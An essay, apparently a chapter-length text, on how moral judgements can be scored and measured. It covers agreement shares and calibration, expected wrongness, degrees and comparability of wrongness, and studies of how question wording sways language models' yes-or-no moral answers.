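An ordinary classifier can output 0.6 for different reasons. If its training data contained a hundred copies of the dinner story, 60 of them labelled "wrong", the best-fitting probability would be 0.6, which equals the agreement share. But a classifier may also output 0.6 for a story unlike any in its data, even if every person would judge that story the same way.

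In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) note that an output of 0.5 could mean either a 50% chance that everyone picks a class or a 100% chance that half of people do, and they propose a way to remove this ambiguity. They collected 32,000 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong and readers vote.

Their solution is to have the model predict a range of possible splits, each with its own probability. The model outputs a positive number, written α, for each class. The predicted share for a class is its α divided by the total of all the αs, and a larger total means that the model is more certain of the split. (The resulting distribution is called a Dirichlet distribution, and the model has to train on the number of votes for each class to learn it.) If the share is *m* and the total is *S*, the standard deviation of the predicted share is

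√( *m*(1 − *m*) / (*S* + 1) )

For the dinner question, αs of 60 for "wrong" and 40 for "not wrong" give an average share of 0.6 saying "wrong", with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The model in effect predicts a divided public. With αs of 0.6 and 0.4, the average is the same, and an ordinary classifier would output 0.6 in both cases. But the standard deviation is now 35 points, and the most likely splits are the extreme ones, in which almost everyone or almost no one says "wrong".

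The demo page for these models, the Allen Institute for AI's *Norms*, includes real outputs. For a person who writes that they never text their friends back because they always forget, the α for "the author is in the wrong" is 1.15 out of a total of 2.91. The predicted share of people who would vote that way is therefore 40%, give or take 25 points, so the prediction is very uncertain. Another model predicts which of two actions people would call less ethical. For fighting with a sibling and volunteering at school, the αs are 12.40 and 0.58, so the predicted share for fighting is 96%, give or take about 6 points.

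Neither output measures severity. Lourie and colleagues collected comparisons between actions because they recognised that norms differ in importance as well as in how much people dispute them. But a vote on which of two acts is worse doesn't measure how much worse it is. In one of their examples, all five workers thought it less ethical to tell a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs, though little was at stake.

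### Checking a number against new raters

Anyone can test a predicted agreement share by asking more people. The standard of success is *calibration*. Predictions are calibrated if, among cases given a probability of 0.6, the predicted outcome happens about 60% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, turns this kind of comparison into a mark for accuracy. It takes the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), subtracts the predicted probability, squares the result and averages over many predictions. Lower scores are better. Here the event is that a new rater says "wrong". If the system predicts *p* and a fraction *q* of raters say "wrong", the average score is

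*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

When *q* is 0.6, a prediction of 0.6 scores 0.24, a prediction of 0.9 scores 0.33 and a prediction of 1 scores 0.40. The system gets the best (lowest) score by predicting the true share. Even then it scores 0.24, because the raters disagree.

The check needs a fair number of raters. The median anecdote in Scruples has eight votes. If the true share is 60%, the share among eight random voters has a standard error of about 17 points, compared with about 5 points among a hundred.

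Whether a moral classifier is calibrated also depends on what the tester counts as the correct answer, so a claim of calibration means little unless the tester says which answer they used. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to a hundred stories on which raters split 60 to 40. Compared with one randomly chosen rater per story, the model's verdict is right about 60% of the time, so it is well calibrated. Compared with the *majority label*, the judgement most raters gave, it is right every time and looks badly underconfident. A model that gave 1.0 to every story would look perfect against majority labels, even though 40% of raters disagreed with each of its answers.

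Lourie and colleagues recommend comparing the whole predicted split with the whole observed split. They also recommend temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's raw scores by the same number before converting them to probabilities. Dividing scores of 2, 1 and 0 by 2 lowers the top class's probability from 67% to 51% but leaves the order of the classes unchanged. The tester picks the divisor that makes the probabilities fit a separate set of examples.

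A model's confidence can predict its errors very well when questions have known answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a test that sorted answers from GPT-4o, already an old model, by temperature-scaled confidence. The error rate fell as confidence rose, with a correlation of −0.97.

The results for moral questions are less reassuring. Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people on 20 of their dilemmas and sorted both the human choices and the models' probabilities into three bands: below 40% for the rule-breaking option, 40–60%, and above 60%. Among the best-matching models from six developers, GPT-4o-Mini matched the human band most often, at 65%, and Claude-Sonnet-4.5 matched it 50% of the time. The test is lenient, because a model at 5% and a population at 39% fall in the same band.

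High confidence may not mean that a model will stick to its answer. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested whether models would give in when nudged by an appeal to an authority or a majority. When their initial confidence was above 0.9, the models gave in at a rate of 41.2% on moral questions and 19.3% on factual ones. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and the difference fell short of conventional statistical significance in a test across six models (*p* = 0.078). But it suggests that a confidence of 0.9 can mean quite different things on moral and factual questions, even in the same model.

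### A credence has no outcome

If the guest's credence that the lie is wrong is 0.6, nothing that happens afterwards will show whether the figure was right. The friend may find out, and may forgive the guest or hold a grudge, but people who know all the lie's consequences can still disagree about whether it was wrong. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for this credence, because that requires comparing it with a known outcome, recorded as 1 or 0.

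A person who gives 0.6 to "the lie is wrong" and 0.6 to "the lie is not wrong" has still made a mistake, because the two have to add up to 1. But 0.6 and 0.4 pass this test, and so do 0.01 and 0.99. MacAskill and colleagues do not claim that people have precise credences in moral theories, and they believe their arguments would work equally well with imprecise ones.

One reply is to check credences against later reflection. Researchers could ask a hundred guests for their credences, let them hear the arguments and think for a month, and then ask for a final verdict. If about 60% of those who said 0.6 decided that their lie was wrong, their credences would be calibrated in a sense. The experiment is feasible, and a system that could predict people's considered opinions would be more useful than one that predicted their first reactions. But it would still be predicting opinions. Guests have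 a motive to forgive themselves, a month of thought may not remove a prejudice that everyone around them shares, and people who hear the same arguments can reach opposite answers. Even if moral truth consisted in what people would accept after ideal reflection, the experiment would not test it directly, because a month of ordinary thought is not ideal reflection.

Another reply is that the consensus of ethicists might stand in for the missing outcome, because they have heard more of the arguments than most people and are better at spotting bad ones. The number would then be an agreement share for a small and unusual population instead of a credence, and it takes a further argument to show that training in ethics makes people's verdicts more accurate as well as more consistent. Consensus is also often missing on the uncertain questions, where a standard would be most useful. Ethicists agree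 that torturing people for fun is wrong, but nobody has a credence of 0.6 about that. They remain divided over eating animals. A system could do very well on the questions that experts have settled and still be no guide to the others.

I don't think credences are useless, since people have to act on something. But a builder who reports a credence cannot claim that testing has shown it to be accurate, whereas the builder of a system that predicts agreement can.

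### Expected wrongness

Suppose the birthday dinner is roast pork from a factory farm, and the exhausted guest sees only two options: to lie and stay at home, or to go and eat it. The guest has a credence of 0.6 that the lie is wrong and rates its severity as 2 out of 10. The guest's credence that eating the pork is wrong is only 0.2, but its severity, if it is wrong, is 9. *Expected wrongness* is credence times severity:

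- lying: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2
- eating the pork: 0.2 × 9 = 1.8

By this measure, going is the greater moral risk, even though the guest thinks the lie is probably wrong and eating the pork is probably fine. A system that gave only the likelier verdict for each act, or only the credences, would make lying look riskier. Going without eating the pork would be better than either option. The calculation also goes wrong if the 0.6 was an agreement share or a model confidence, unless the guest has a reason to hold a credence equal to that number.

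The idea comes from a more general rule. MacAskill and colleagues argue that, under certain conditions, people who are morally uncertain should maximise expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. For each option *A*, one takes the choiceworthiness *CW*ᵢ(*A*) that each moral theory *T*ᵢ gives it, multiplies it by one's credence *C*(*T*ᵢ) in the theory, and adds up the results:

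*EC*(*A*) = Σ *C*(*T*ᵢ) × *CW*ᵢ(*A*)

The product of credence and severity is a simplified version in which an act is neutral if it isn't wrong. It leaves out any good the act might do, such as the friend's pleasure at seeing the guest.

MacAskill and colleagues defend the rule partly by arguing against doing whatever is most likely to be permissible. In one case, a person has 51% credence in a view on which option A is permissible and option B is slightly wrong, and 49% in a view on which A is gravely wrong and B is permissible. Choosing A for the extra 2 percentage points seems reckless. In another case, Susan is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters morally. Two of her three options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while the third is slightly wrong on both. They think she should take the third. Susan's credence that this option is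 wrong is 1, so a system that reported only credences would rank it last.

All of this assumes that severities can be compared across moral outlooks. The 2 may come from an outlook in which honesty between friends matters a great deal, and the 9 from one in which animal suffering does. An outlook may determine that one difference in severity is three times as large as another without fixing the unit, just as temperatures can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Halving every figure in the outlook concerned with animals changes nothing within it, but turns the 9 into 4.5 and the expected wrongness of eating the pork into 0.9, which makes lying the worse option. Any severity below 6 for the pork would have this effect. MacAskill and colleagues therefore limit their argument for the rule to theories that have a common unit and determine how many times larger one difference in severity is than another.

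They suggest rescaling each theory's figures to have the same variance when the theories measure differences but share no unit. This has the same drawback as the similar step in Takeshita and colleagues' system. If the variance is measured over only two options, the rescaling removes severity, and the guest again follows whichever outlook seems more likely.

A common unit does not remove every problem. An absolutist may hold that lying is infinitely worse than failing to save a life. If someone is 1% confident in that view and could save ten lives by lying, the 1% outweighs the other 99%, because 1% of infinity is still infinite. MacAskill and colleagues reply that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, as with a tiny chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. They admit that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution. They also suggest treating absolutism as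 a theory that only ranks options, which could put every lie below every honest act without giving a severity to multiply by the 1%.

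## Whether wrongness comes in degrees that can be measured

Multiplying a credence by a severity of 2 or 9 takes for granted that the seriousness of a wrong is a quantity. Anyone who gives acts moral scores relies on an argument like this:

1. Some wrongs are worse than others.
2. So wrongness comes in degrees.
3. Every degree has a place on a single scale.
4. So we can average people's ratings on that scale and compare the results.

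Few people would dispute the opening claim, but each later step brings in something that the one before it didn't contain.

### Seriously wrong and simply wrong

Some Stoics denied that wrongness comes in degrees. They held that all moral mistakes are equal, because small and large ones are equally failures to act correctly. Hurka (2019), in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, takes the common view that murder is more seriously wrong than stealing a car, which is more seriously wrong than breaking a promise to have lunch. A more serious wrong calls for more guilt and blame, so people can check a ranking by asking how guilty each act should make someone feel. The check is imperfect, since motives also affect how people react.

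Hurka still concedes to the Stoics that an act is either permissible or not, so in that sense no act can be more wrong than another. He compares wrongness to being over six feet tall. A person is either over six feet or not, but someone of six feet ten is over by much more than someone of six feet one. The seriousness of a wrong is like the distance above six feet. A permission therefore either holds or doesn't, while breaches of a prohibition can be more or less serious. That some wrongs are worse than others shows that wrongness comes in degrees only if "wrongness" means seriousness.

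Degrees of wrongness have to come from whatever makes an act wrong. Hurka gets them from Ross's theory, in which duties have different strengths. Not every theory allows for degrees. Under one of Kant's tests, an act is wrong if a world in which everyone acted on the same principle would be self-contradictory, and self-contradiction doesn't come in degrees. Hurka says that, on a straightforward reading, this makes a lying promise about lunch as serious as murder, which he counts against the theory.

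Even with Ross's duties, there is more than one way to work out how wrong an act is. Suppose one act violates a duty of strength 10 and fulfils a duty of strength 6, while another violates a duty of strength 6 and fulfils a duty of strength 1. On what Hurka calls the absolute strength view, only the violated duty matters, so the first act is more serious, by 10 to 6. On the gap view, which subtracts the strength of the fulfilled duty from that of the violated one, the first act is less serious, with a gap of 4 against 5.

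Hurka prefers the gap view for duties to do good. Someone who ought to save ten people from drowning, but saves only six to avoid missing the start of a television programme, deserves some credit for the six. Hurka is less sure about duties such as not killing. A doctor who kills one person and uses the organs to save five patients has committed an act roughly as terrible as any other murder. But the absolute strength view also implies that this killing is exactly as serious as one that saved only two patients, which is hard to believe.

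His solution for such duties is to mix the two measures. Suppose that killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least twenty lives, so that the duty not to kill is as strong as a duty to save twenty. Killing one person to save *n* others, where *n* is less than 20, then has an absolute strength of 20 and a gap of 20 − *n*. With equal weights, the seriousness is

(20 + 20 − *n*) / 2 = 20 − *n*/2

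Killing one person to save five is as serious as failing to save 17.5 people. Killing one to save nineteen is still as serious as failing to save 10.5, although killing one to save twenty would be permissible.

The choice of measure matters for small wrongs too. With the earlier weights of 6 against the birthday-dinner lie and 4 in its favour, the lie's severity is 6 by absolute strength, 2 by the gap and 4 by an equal mixture of the two. Two people who agreed on every fact and duty could therefore report different severities if they used different measures. Hurka admits that he has no decisive argument against using the gap for everything.

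### Better and worse without a line

In *Morality by degrees*, Alastair Norcross (2020) defends a scalar form of consequentialism, which judges acts by how good their results are compared with those of the alternatives. Because results vary by degrees, he sees no reason to sort acts into right and wrong, at least at the foundations of morality. On his theory, acts are only better or worse than the alternatives, and morality makes no demands.

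Norcross (2006), in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, argues for this with an example about charity. Suppose that people must give at least 10% of their income. Smith is hesitating between 9% and 10%, and Jones, who earns the same, between 11% and 12%. Only Smith's choice determines whether he meets the requirement, but the extra 1% would do as much good from either of them. A utilitarian who has time to persuade only one of them has no reason to prefer Smith.

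In a sharper version, both men are required to give $10,000. Smith is deciding between giving $10,000 and $9,000, and Jones between $9,000 and $7,999. Persuading Jones to give the larger amount raises one dollar more, but only Smith can be moved from doing wrong to doing right. If the line between right and wrong mattered in itself, crossing it should be worth more than a dollar, but Norcross thinks no utilitarian would consider it more important to persuade Smith. He adds that any threshold is arbitrary, much like the convention of giving medals to the top three runners.

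The example seems to show that crossing the line adds no value for a consequentialist, but not that there is no line. Lawlor (2009) replies that the argument shows only that consequentialists don't care about permissibility, and that there is nothing wrong with deriving an absolute like "wrong" from a property that has degrees. Shelly Kagan, whom Norcross (2025) quotes in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, argues that calling an act required adds no new reason to do it but indicates that the existing reasons settle the matter.

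Norcross answers that there is no such property as being required. People use "right" for many different standards, and the conversation determines which one they mean. In one conversation, an act may count as right only if it is the best available. In another, it may only have to be no worse than sitting beside a pond discussing Ayn Rand while children drown. Norcross allows that people with that standard could truly call their inaction permissible, though it would be much better if they saved the children and much better if they talked differently. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject the theory, because they believe the speakers have said something false.

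Elinor Mason objects in *Degrees and Demands* that morality does make demands, though sometimes in degrees. One of her cases is a doctor who must respect an adult's refusal of life-saving treatment but must not let parents refuse it for their child. Norcross replies that the reasons to save the child may just be immensely stronger, and that very strong reasons feel like commands. It is hard to see what evidence could decide between these descriptions, because the doctor does the same thing under both.

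Hurka and Norcross disagree less than they appear to. Hurka also thinks that, for duties to do good, the line between right and wrong doesn't matter in itself, since saving nineteen people instead of twenty is worse by the same amount as saving two instead of three. They disagree about killing, lying and promising. On Hurka's mixed measure, a killing that saves three people is half a life less serious than one that saves two, but going from nineteen people saved to twenty removes all 10.5 remaining units of seriousness. Norcross admits that his argument is hard to use against deontologists, who think that some acts are wrong for reasons other than their results. For them, keeping a promise differs importantly from breaking it, however similar the acts are otherwise. So whether the line matters depends on whether there are duties that don't rest only on results, and ratings of acts can't settle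 that.

On Norcross's view, the question "How wrong is the dinner lie?" is also incomplete. The lie may be better than not turning up and worse than admitting to being tired. Anyone scoring it would have to specify which alternative they are comparing it with.

### Acts that are a bit of both

Martin Peterson's *Ethics in the Gray Area* explores the idea that some acts are neither entirely right nor entirely wrong. On this view, a score of 0.6 could mean that the dinner lie is wrong to degree 0.6. Hurka could not accept that reading, because he holds that the lie is either permissible or wrong, and that degrees measure only how serious a wrong act is.

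One of Peterson's arguments is about what he calls deontic leaps. When two moral considerations conflict, a tiny change in one can change which of them outweighs the other. On the standard view, the act then jumps from entirely right to entirely wrong, which seems out of proportion to the change. Crisp (2016), in *Rightness, parsimony, and consequentialism*, defends the standard view against this argument. Andric and Tanyi (2016), in *Multi-dimensional consequentialism and degrees of rightness*, conclude that even people who share Peterson's belief in several independent moral considerations should hold that each act is either entirely right or entirely wrong.

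We can explain the feeling that an act is partly right and partly wrong more simply, without making the act itself partly wrong. The reasons can conflict, and the guest can owe the friend an apology, even if lying was the right choice overall. But this doesn't refute Peterson. *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way* (Sinhababu, 2018) also treats rightness and wrongness as varying continuously, and tries to build a consequentialist theory that fits how people ordinarily talk about them.

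### When neither option is better

Even if acts do have degrees of some moral quality, they may not fit on a single scale. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, but two acts may be such that neither has more of the quality and they don't have it equally.

The friend from the birthday dinner might write a weak short story and ask the guest for an opinion. The guest could gently say that it is weak, which would hurt the friend but help with the next draft, or could praise the one good scene and leave it there. The first answer is more honest and the second is kinder, and the guest may think carefully and still find neither morally better.

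The *small-improvement argument* tests whether the two options are equally good by making one slightly better. Suppose the honest answer also included a useful suggestion about the ending, which would certainly improve it. If the original answer had been exactly as good as the praise, the improved one would have to be better than the praise, just as adding a gram to one side tips a balanced pair of scales. But the suggestion does not seem to settle the choice between honesty and kindness, so the original options were not equal, although neither was better.

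Two things might be *incomparable*, meaning that no comparison of overall goodness holds between them. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that they might instead be *on a par*, which is a fourth way of being comparable, besides "better", "worse" and "equally good".

Her reason for thinking so is known as the chaining argument. It starts with a much worse version of the tactful praise, in which the guest calls the story a masterpiece and urges the friend to resign from work and write. The honest answer is plainly better than this one, so the two are comparable. Small steps, each improving the bad answer in a single respect, then turn it into the tactful praise. If no such step can make a comparable pair incomparable, the tactful praise is also comparable with the honest answer. Since none of the three usual relations holds between them, there must be a fourth.

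*Parity and Comparability* raises an objection to this part of Chang's case. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) argues that Chang's chain argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". It resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. If Elson is right, the argument does not rule out incomparability.

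The small-improvement argument may fail because one answer is better and the guest cannot tell which, or because "better" is too vague to apply definitely here (Chang argues against the vagueness explanation). One remedy is to score each option with a range. If honesty gets 4 to 8 and kindness gets 5 to 7, a small improvement moves honesty to 4.1 to 8.1, and the ranges still overlap. This reproduces the guest's reaction and is sensible if the problem is ignorance or vagueness. But Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* argues that representing values by intervals is incompatible with parity, and gives a mathematical proof. If she is right about parity, ranges misrepresent the relation between the options too.

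The same difficulty can arise between two wrongs. It may be impossible to rank revealing a friend's secret against mocking the friend in public, even though murder is worse than both. An order with such gaps is still useful, but it cannot place every act on a single scale.

### "Up to you" is not the midpoint

Saying that a choice is up to someone means that they may do the act or leave it undone, however good or bad either choice would be. "Up to you" therefore need not be the midpoint of a scale from "bad" to "good", although Delphi's three classes can be read that way and the pressure scale in Social Chemistry has "discretionary" as its central step.

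| Act | May you do it? | May you leave it undone? | Which is morally better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating an apple | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Refusing to lend a neighbour a ladder you aren't using | Yes | Yes | Lending it |
| Travelling to an epidemic, at great risk, to treat the sick | Yes | Yes | Going |
| Posting a box of tablets that would end the epidemic | Yes | No | Posting it |

The two epidemic cases come from Norcross, who uses a doctor to explain the usual idea of a *supererogatory* act, one that is better than duty requires. Going and staying at home are both up to the doctor, but going is far better. If "up to you" meant a score of zero, both would get zero. If going got a high score instead, the scale would no longer show that the doctor was free to stay. Recording permission and goodness separately would avoid this problem. Norcross would keep only the last column, and explains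 acts beyond duty as acts that are much better than one would expect of a reasonably decent person.

Such a scale would also get some cases wrong if it treated praise as negative blame. Hurka points out that murder deserves great blame, but not murdering anyone deserves no praise, because people expect it. Some required acts do deserve praise, however. He mentions Jean Chrétien's pride in keeping Canada out of the Iraq War. If the decision was right, his pride seems justified by the harm the decision prevented, although he lost nothing politically by it. Hurka would not apply the gap view here, because a leader who rightly chooses a national health service over a slightly less valuable education reform deserves credit for all the good done, not just the amount by which it exceeds what the reform would have done.

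Averaging makes the confusion worse. If half of a group think that reporting a friend for shoplifting is very good and half think it very bad, the average is in the middle. It is also in the middle if everyone thinks the choice is up to the person. Delphi's acceptability score, which subtracts the probability of a negative judgement from that of a positive one, has the same defect. It is zero both when the model splits its probability evenly between the extremes and when it puts all of it on the act being discretionary.

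### What an average assumes

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by how much one can change their numbers without losing information. Three of his types are relevant to measuring wrongness.

| Scale | What the numbers convey | Changes that lose nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Any change that keeps the order | Places in a race |
| Interval | Order and the relative size of differences | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius |
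| Ratio | All of this, and how many times larger one amount is than another | Multiplying by a positive number | Weight in kilograms |

Norcross needs only an interval scale to say how much better one act is than another, but saying that one act is "twice as wrong" as another requires a ratio scale, on which zero means not wrong at all.

Suppose two raters, Priya and Tom, score the wrongness of two acts from 0 to 10. Priya gives act A 0 and act B 4. Tom gives A 9 and B 4. The mean is 4.5 for A and 4 for B, so A appears worse.

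Taking the square root of every score changes Priya's to 0 for A and 2 for B, and Tom's to 3 for A and 2 for B. Priya still thinks B is worse and Tom still thinks A is worse, so if the scores were only ordinal, no information has been lost. But the mean is now 1.5 for A and 2 for B, so B appears to be worse. We cannot tell from the raters' orderings which set of averages to believe. Counting how many raters put each act higher uses only the order, and gives a tie.

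The original average assumes that a point stands for the same amount of wrongness everywhere on the scale and for both raters. Without that assumption, Tom's gap of 5 points may not outweigh Priya's gap of 4. The raters can have different zeros, since adding 3 to both of Priya's scores raises both means equally, but they need to share a unit. If one of Priya's points is worth more than 1.25 of Tom's, her gap is larger and B comes out worse.

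Researchers could look for evidence that the steps on a scale of wrongness are equal by asking raters to compare them, for example whether the step from a broken lunch promise to car theft is larger than the step from car theft to murder. If a rater answers many such questions consistently, it becomes more plausible that the rater's scores form an interval scale. But this would not establish that two raters' units are the same size, since both could be consistent even if one felt everything twice as strongly. Giving all raters the same verbal label for each number may help, as long as they understand labels such as "very bad" in the same way.

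### How far rough scores reach

Hurka thinks that the intuitions people use to rank duties also give them rough measures of strength. The duty not to murder is surely more than ten times as strong as the duty to keep a promise. He adds that a theory like Ross's needs such measures, because it has to add up several duties that favour the same act and weigh duties that an act will only probably fulfil. Someone who breaks a lunch promise rather than drive with failing brakes is comparing a certain small wrong with a small chance of killing somebody, and a ranking of the two duties isn't enough to make that comparison.

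Average scores are defensible in clear cases, where raters agree on which act is worse. If Priya gives murder 10 and queue-jumping 1, while Tom gives them 9 and 2, murder has the higher mean after any change to the scores that keeps each rater's order, even if the change is different for each rater. A little dissent is unlikely to reverse the result. If 99 of 100 raters put car theft above a broken lunch promise, the average reverses that order only if the dissenter's gap is larger than the other 99 gaps combined, which we can rule out without a precise unit of wrongness.

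The defence is much weaker for acts like A and B, whose order depends on whether two people's units match to within 25%. It also doesn't help when the two acts are on a par or incomparable, because it still assumes that each act has a position on the scale, even if only a rough one. A reliable ranking also doesn't show where the line between wrong and permissible falls. The guest may be sure that the dinner lie is worse than taking the last slice of cake and much less serious than stealing a car, but still not know whether telling it would be wrong.

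## Whether the answer survives a rewording of the question

The guest who pretended to be ill could ask a chatbot "Do you approve of my lie?" or "Do you oppose my lie?" If the chatbot has a judgement about the lie, it should say yes to one question and no to the other. If it says no to both, the guest can't tell from either answer how it judges the lie, and can get a different verdict by changing the verb. A score should likewise stay roughly the same when only the wording of the question changes.

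"Approve" and "oppose" aren't perfect opposites, since someone who doesn't care either way can honestly say no to both. One such pair of answers is therefore little evidence that a model is inconsistent. Indifference is a less plausible explanation when the model says no to both questions on many dilemmas but takes a side when it can answer in its own words.

Delphi's builders anticipated part of this problem when they added grammatical variants and reversed rules to its training data. In 2022 Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir gave Delphi questionnaires that psychologists use to measure people's moral outlooks. They found some inconsistencies, but Delphi's answers tended to reflect the moral principles of the groups who had labelled its training data. A system can have a recognisable outlook over many questions and still give an unreliable answer to someone who asks only one.

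### Saying no to both questions

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, put the same moral dilemmas to language models and to samples of Americans. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no" however the question was worded, so reversing the question reversed their advice. The people did not have this bias. The models also had a stronger omission bias (a preference for doing nothing over acting) than the people did. Both biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. Comparisons of models with and without fine-tuning suggested that the biases come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

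The lean towards "no" is easier to call a mistake than omission bias, because no moral theory recommends approving of an act when the question contains one verb and disapproving of it when the question contains another. Many people believe that killing is worse than letting die, and a model's preference for inaction may be a stronger version of that view.

### Separating a verdict from the word that carries it

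A model could answer "no" more often because the answer rejects what the question proposes, because of the word itself, or because the word comes last in "answer yes or no". Comparing "approve" and "oppose" wordings does not separate these causes. Huang (2026) varied them independently in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*.

The study tests ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 dilemmas. The models run in 23 configurations, which differ mainly in how much reasoning a model may do before answering. Nineteen of the dilemmas keep the wording of earlier studies, including the one by Cheung and colleagues. Each dilemma offers a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and keeping the rule. Each of the 1.35 million trials took place in a fresh conversation, so no model could see its earlier answers and match them. The main results use 18 of the dilemmas, because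 some models refused to answer the two about a vet.

The dinner lie can stand in for one of these dilemmas, with lying as the course that breaks a rule. Let *p*₊ be the probability that a model sides with the lie when "yes" is the answer that does so ("Do you approve?"), and *p*₋ the probability when "no" is that answer ("Do you oppose?"). Then

*z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1

*b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋

The first quantity, *z*, estimates the model's stance, from −1 (always against the lie) to 1 (always for it). The second, *b*, measures the pull of the answer, from −1 (always "no") to 1 (always "yes"). Here are three invented models:

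| | Says yes to "Do you approve?" (*p*₊) | Says no to "Do you oppose?" (*p*₋) | Stance *z* | Pull *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 70% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 30% | 90% | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Model 3 | 80% | 40% | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Models 2 and 3 lean towards the lie by the same small amount. Someone who asked only "Do you approve?" would conclude that Model 2 opposes the lie and Model 3 strongly supports it.

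Reversing the order of the options separates the effect of the word from the effect of its position. Suppose Model 2's pull is −0.6 when the instruction is "answer yes or no" and −0.2 when it is "answer no or yes". Half the sum is −0.4, the pull towards the word "no" wherever it appears. Half the difference is −0.2, the pull towards whichever option comes last.

This still leaves the word "no" tied to the negative verdict, so Huang also had the models answer in letters, with "A" for yes and "B" for no in some trials and the reverse in others. Combining two verbs, two assignments of letters and two printed orders gives eight versions of each question. Averaging suitably over these versions cancels out any preference for the letter A or for the first option. A model may still tend to affirm whatever the question proposes, so that it both approves of the lie and opposes it. Huang calls this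 remaining tendency verdict attachment.

### What moved the answers

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, had an apparent pull of −0.91 in the ordinary yes-or-no comparison. It said no to almost everything, whichever course that favoured. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of the pull and the last position for −0.21, while verdict attachment was close to zero (+0.04). These figures are less reliable than the size of the study suggests, because the scoring program could not read many of the model's replies. Only 43% of the planned sets of matched yes-or-no answers were complete, and the letter test is based on 11 dilemmas.

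GPT-5.6-Luna gave nearly the opposite result. With no reasoning, its apparent pull was −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero, so an auditor who asked each question both ways would have passed it. But when it answered in letters, its verdict attachment was +0.42 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.58), the largest in the study. The attachment also appeared with four other pairs of labels and at all three levels of reasoning, though it was weaker when the model reasoned more.

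It is not obvious how these two results fit together, since a general preference for affirming should also produce extra yeses in the ordinary comparison. Perhaps a pull towards the word "no" cancels it there, or perhaps the preference arises mainly when the model has to translate its verdict into a code. A further experiment gives some reason for caution about the +0.42. Huang replaced the swap of one verb with two fully rewritten questions, roughly like "Should the guest pretend to be ill?" and "Should the guest admit to being tired?" Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, no longer distinguishable from zero, and a pull of −0.29 towards "no" appeared where there had been almost none. The safest conclusion is that an ordinary two-way check can miss a large bias, and that the size of the bias depends on both the model and the way the question is asked.

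Every configuration had at least one pull for which Huang's interval excluded zero. With so many comparisons, some intervals would exclude zero by chance, but 20 of the 23 configurations still had a pull that passed a stricter test, which also ignored very small effects. Newer models were not reliably better. More reasoning usually reduced the largest pulls towards a word or position. Sonnet 4.5's apparent pull shrank by 0.70, but GPT-5.4-mini's rose from 0.01 to 0.19 with a little reasoning and was still 0.11 with a lot.

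A model can also look steady because the test questions are easy for it. Huang describes the answers with a curve:

*p*± = 1 / (1 + *e*^−((*θ* ± *m*)/*s*))

Here *θ* is the model's stance on the dilemma, which Huang measures separately with graded questions, *m* is the strength of the pull, and *s* is how gradually the answers change from no to yes as the stance changes. With *m* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.2, the probabilities are 73% and 27% on a dilemma where the model is evenly balanced (*θ* = 0), so the wording makes a difference of 46 percentage points. They are 99% and 95% on a dilemma where its stance is firm (*θ* = 0.8). The pull is equally strong in both, but a test of only clear cases would hardly detect it.

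GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to balanced on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed little pull from the wording, which is fairly good evidence of steadiness. Gemini 3 Flash was close to balanced on only three, so its small average pulls are much weaker evidence. A benchmark such as ETHICS, built from cases that do not divide people, may be a poor test of sensitivity to wording. The dinner lie does divide people and would probably be a better test, provided that the model is also close to balanced on it.

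### Ratings and decisions in the model's own words

In the graded questions, the model rated how morally acceptable each course of action was. Huang used 24 versions, which varied the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), which end of the scale meant "acceptable", the wording ("acceptable", "right" or "should") and which course the model rated. A model's stance is its average rating of the rule-breaking course minus its average rating of the alternative, with both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For example, if a model rates telling the lie 6 out of 10 and going to the dinner 8 out of 10, its stance is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

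Across equivalent versions of a question, the typical spread in a configuration's stance was between 0.10 and 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the pulls in the yes-or-no questions reached about 0.9. This comparison favours ratings, but it is inexact because the first figure is a typical spread and the second is the largest difference between two probabilities. Some individual ratings were also much less steady than is typical. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's stance on one assisted-suicide dilemma was +0.35 with a spread of 0.42, so even its direction is uncertain.

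Repeating a question in the same words does not reveal most of the variation between differently worded versions. In the typical configuration, about 90% of the variance between versions came from the wording and only about 10% from chance differences between repeats. Someone who gets "6 out of 10" five times in a row has learned that the model answers that wording consistently, but a different wording could still produce a different number.

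The models also wrote what they would do in their own words, with no options to choose from, and other models from two families then classified the decisions. Classifiers from both families found a definite decision in 97.5% of about 23,000 replies, and in those replies they always agreed on the chosen course of action. These decisions agreed well with the ratings. The median configuration had a correlation of 0.87 across dilemmas. The stance *z* from the balanced yes-or-no questions agreed with the free-text decisions equally well, so even a biased format can be useful if one asks every version and combines the answers.

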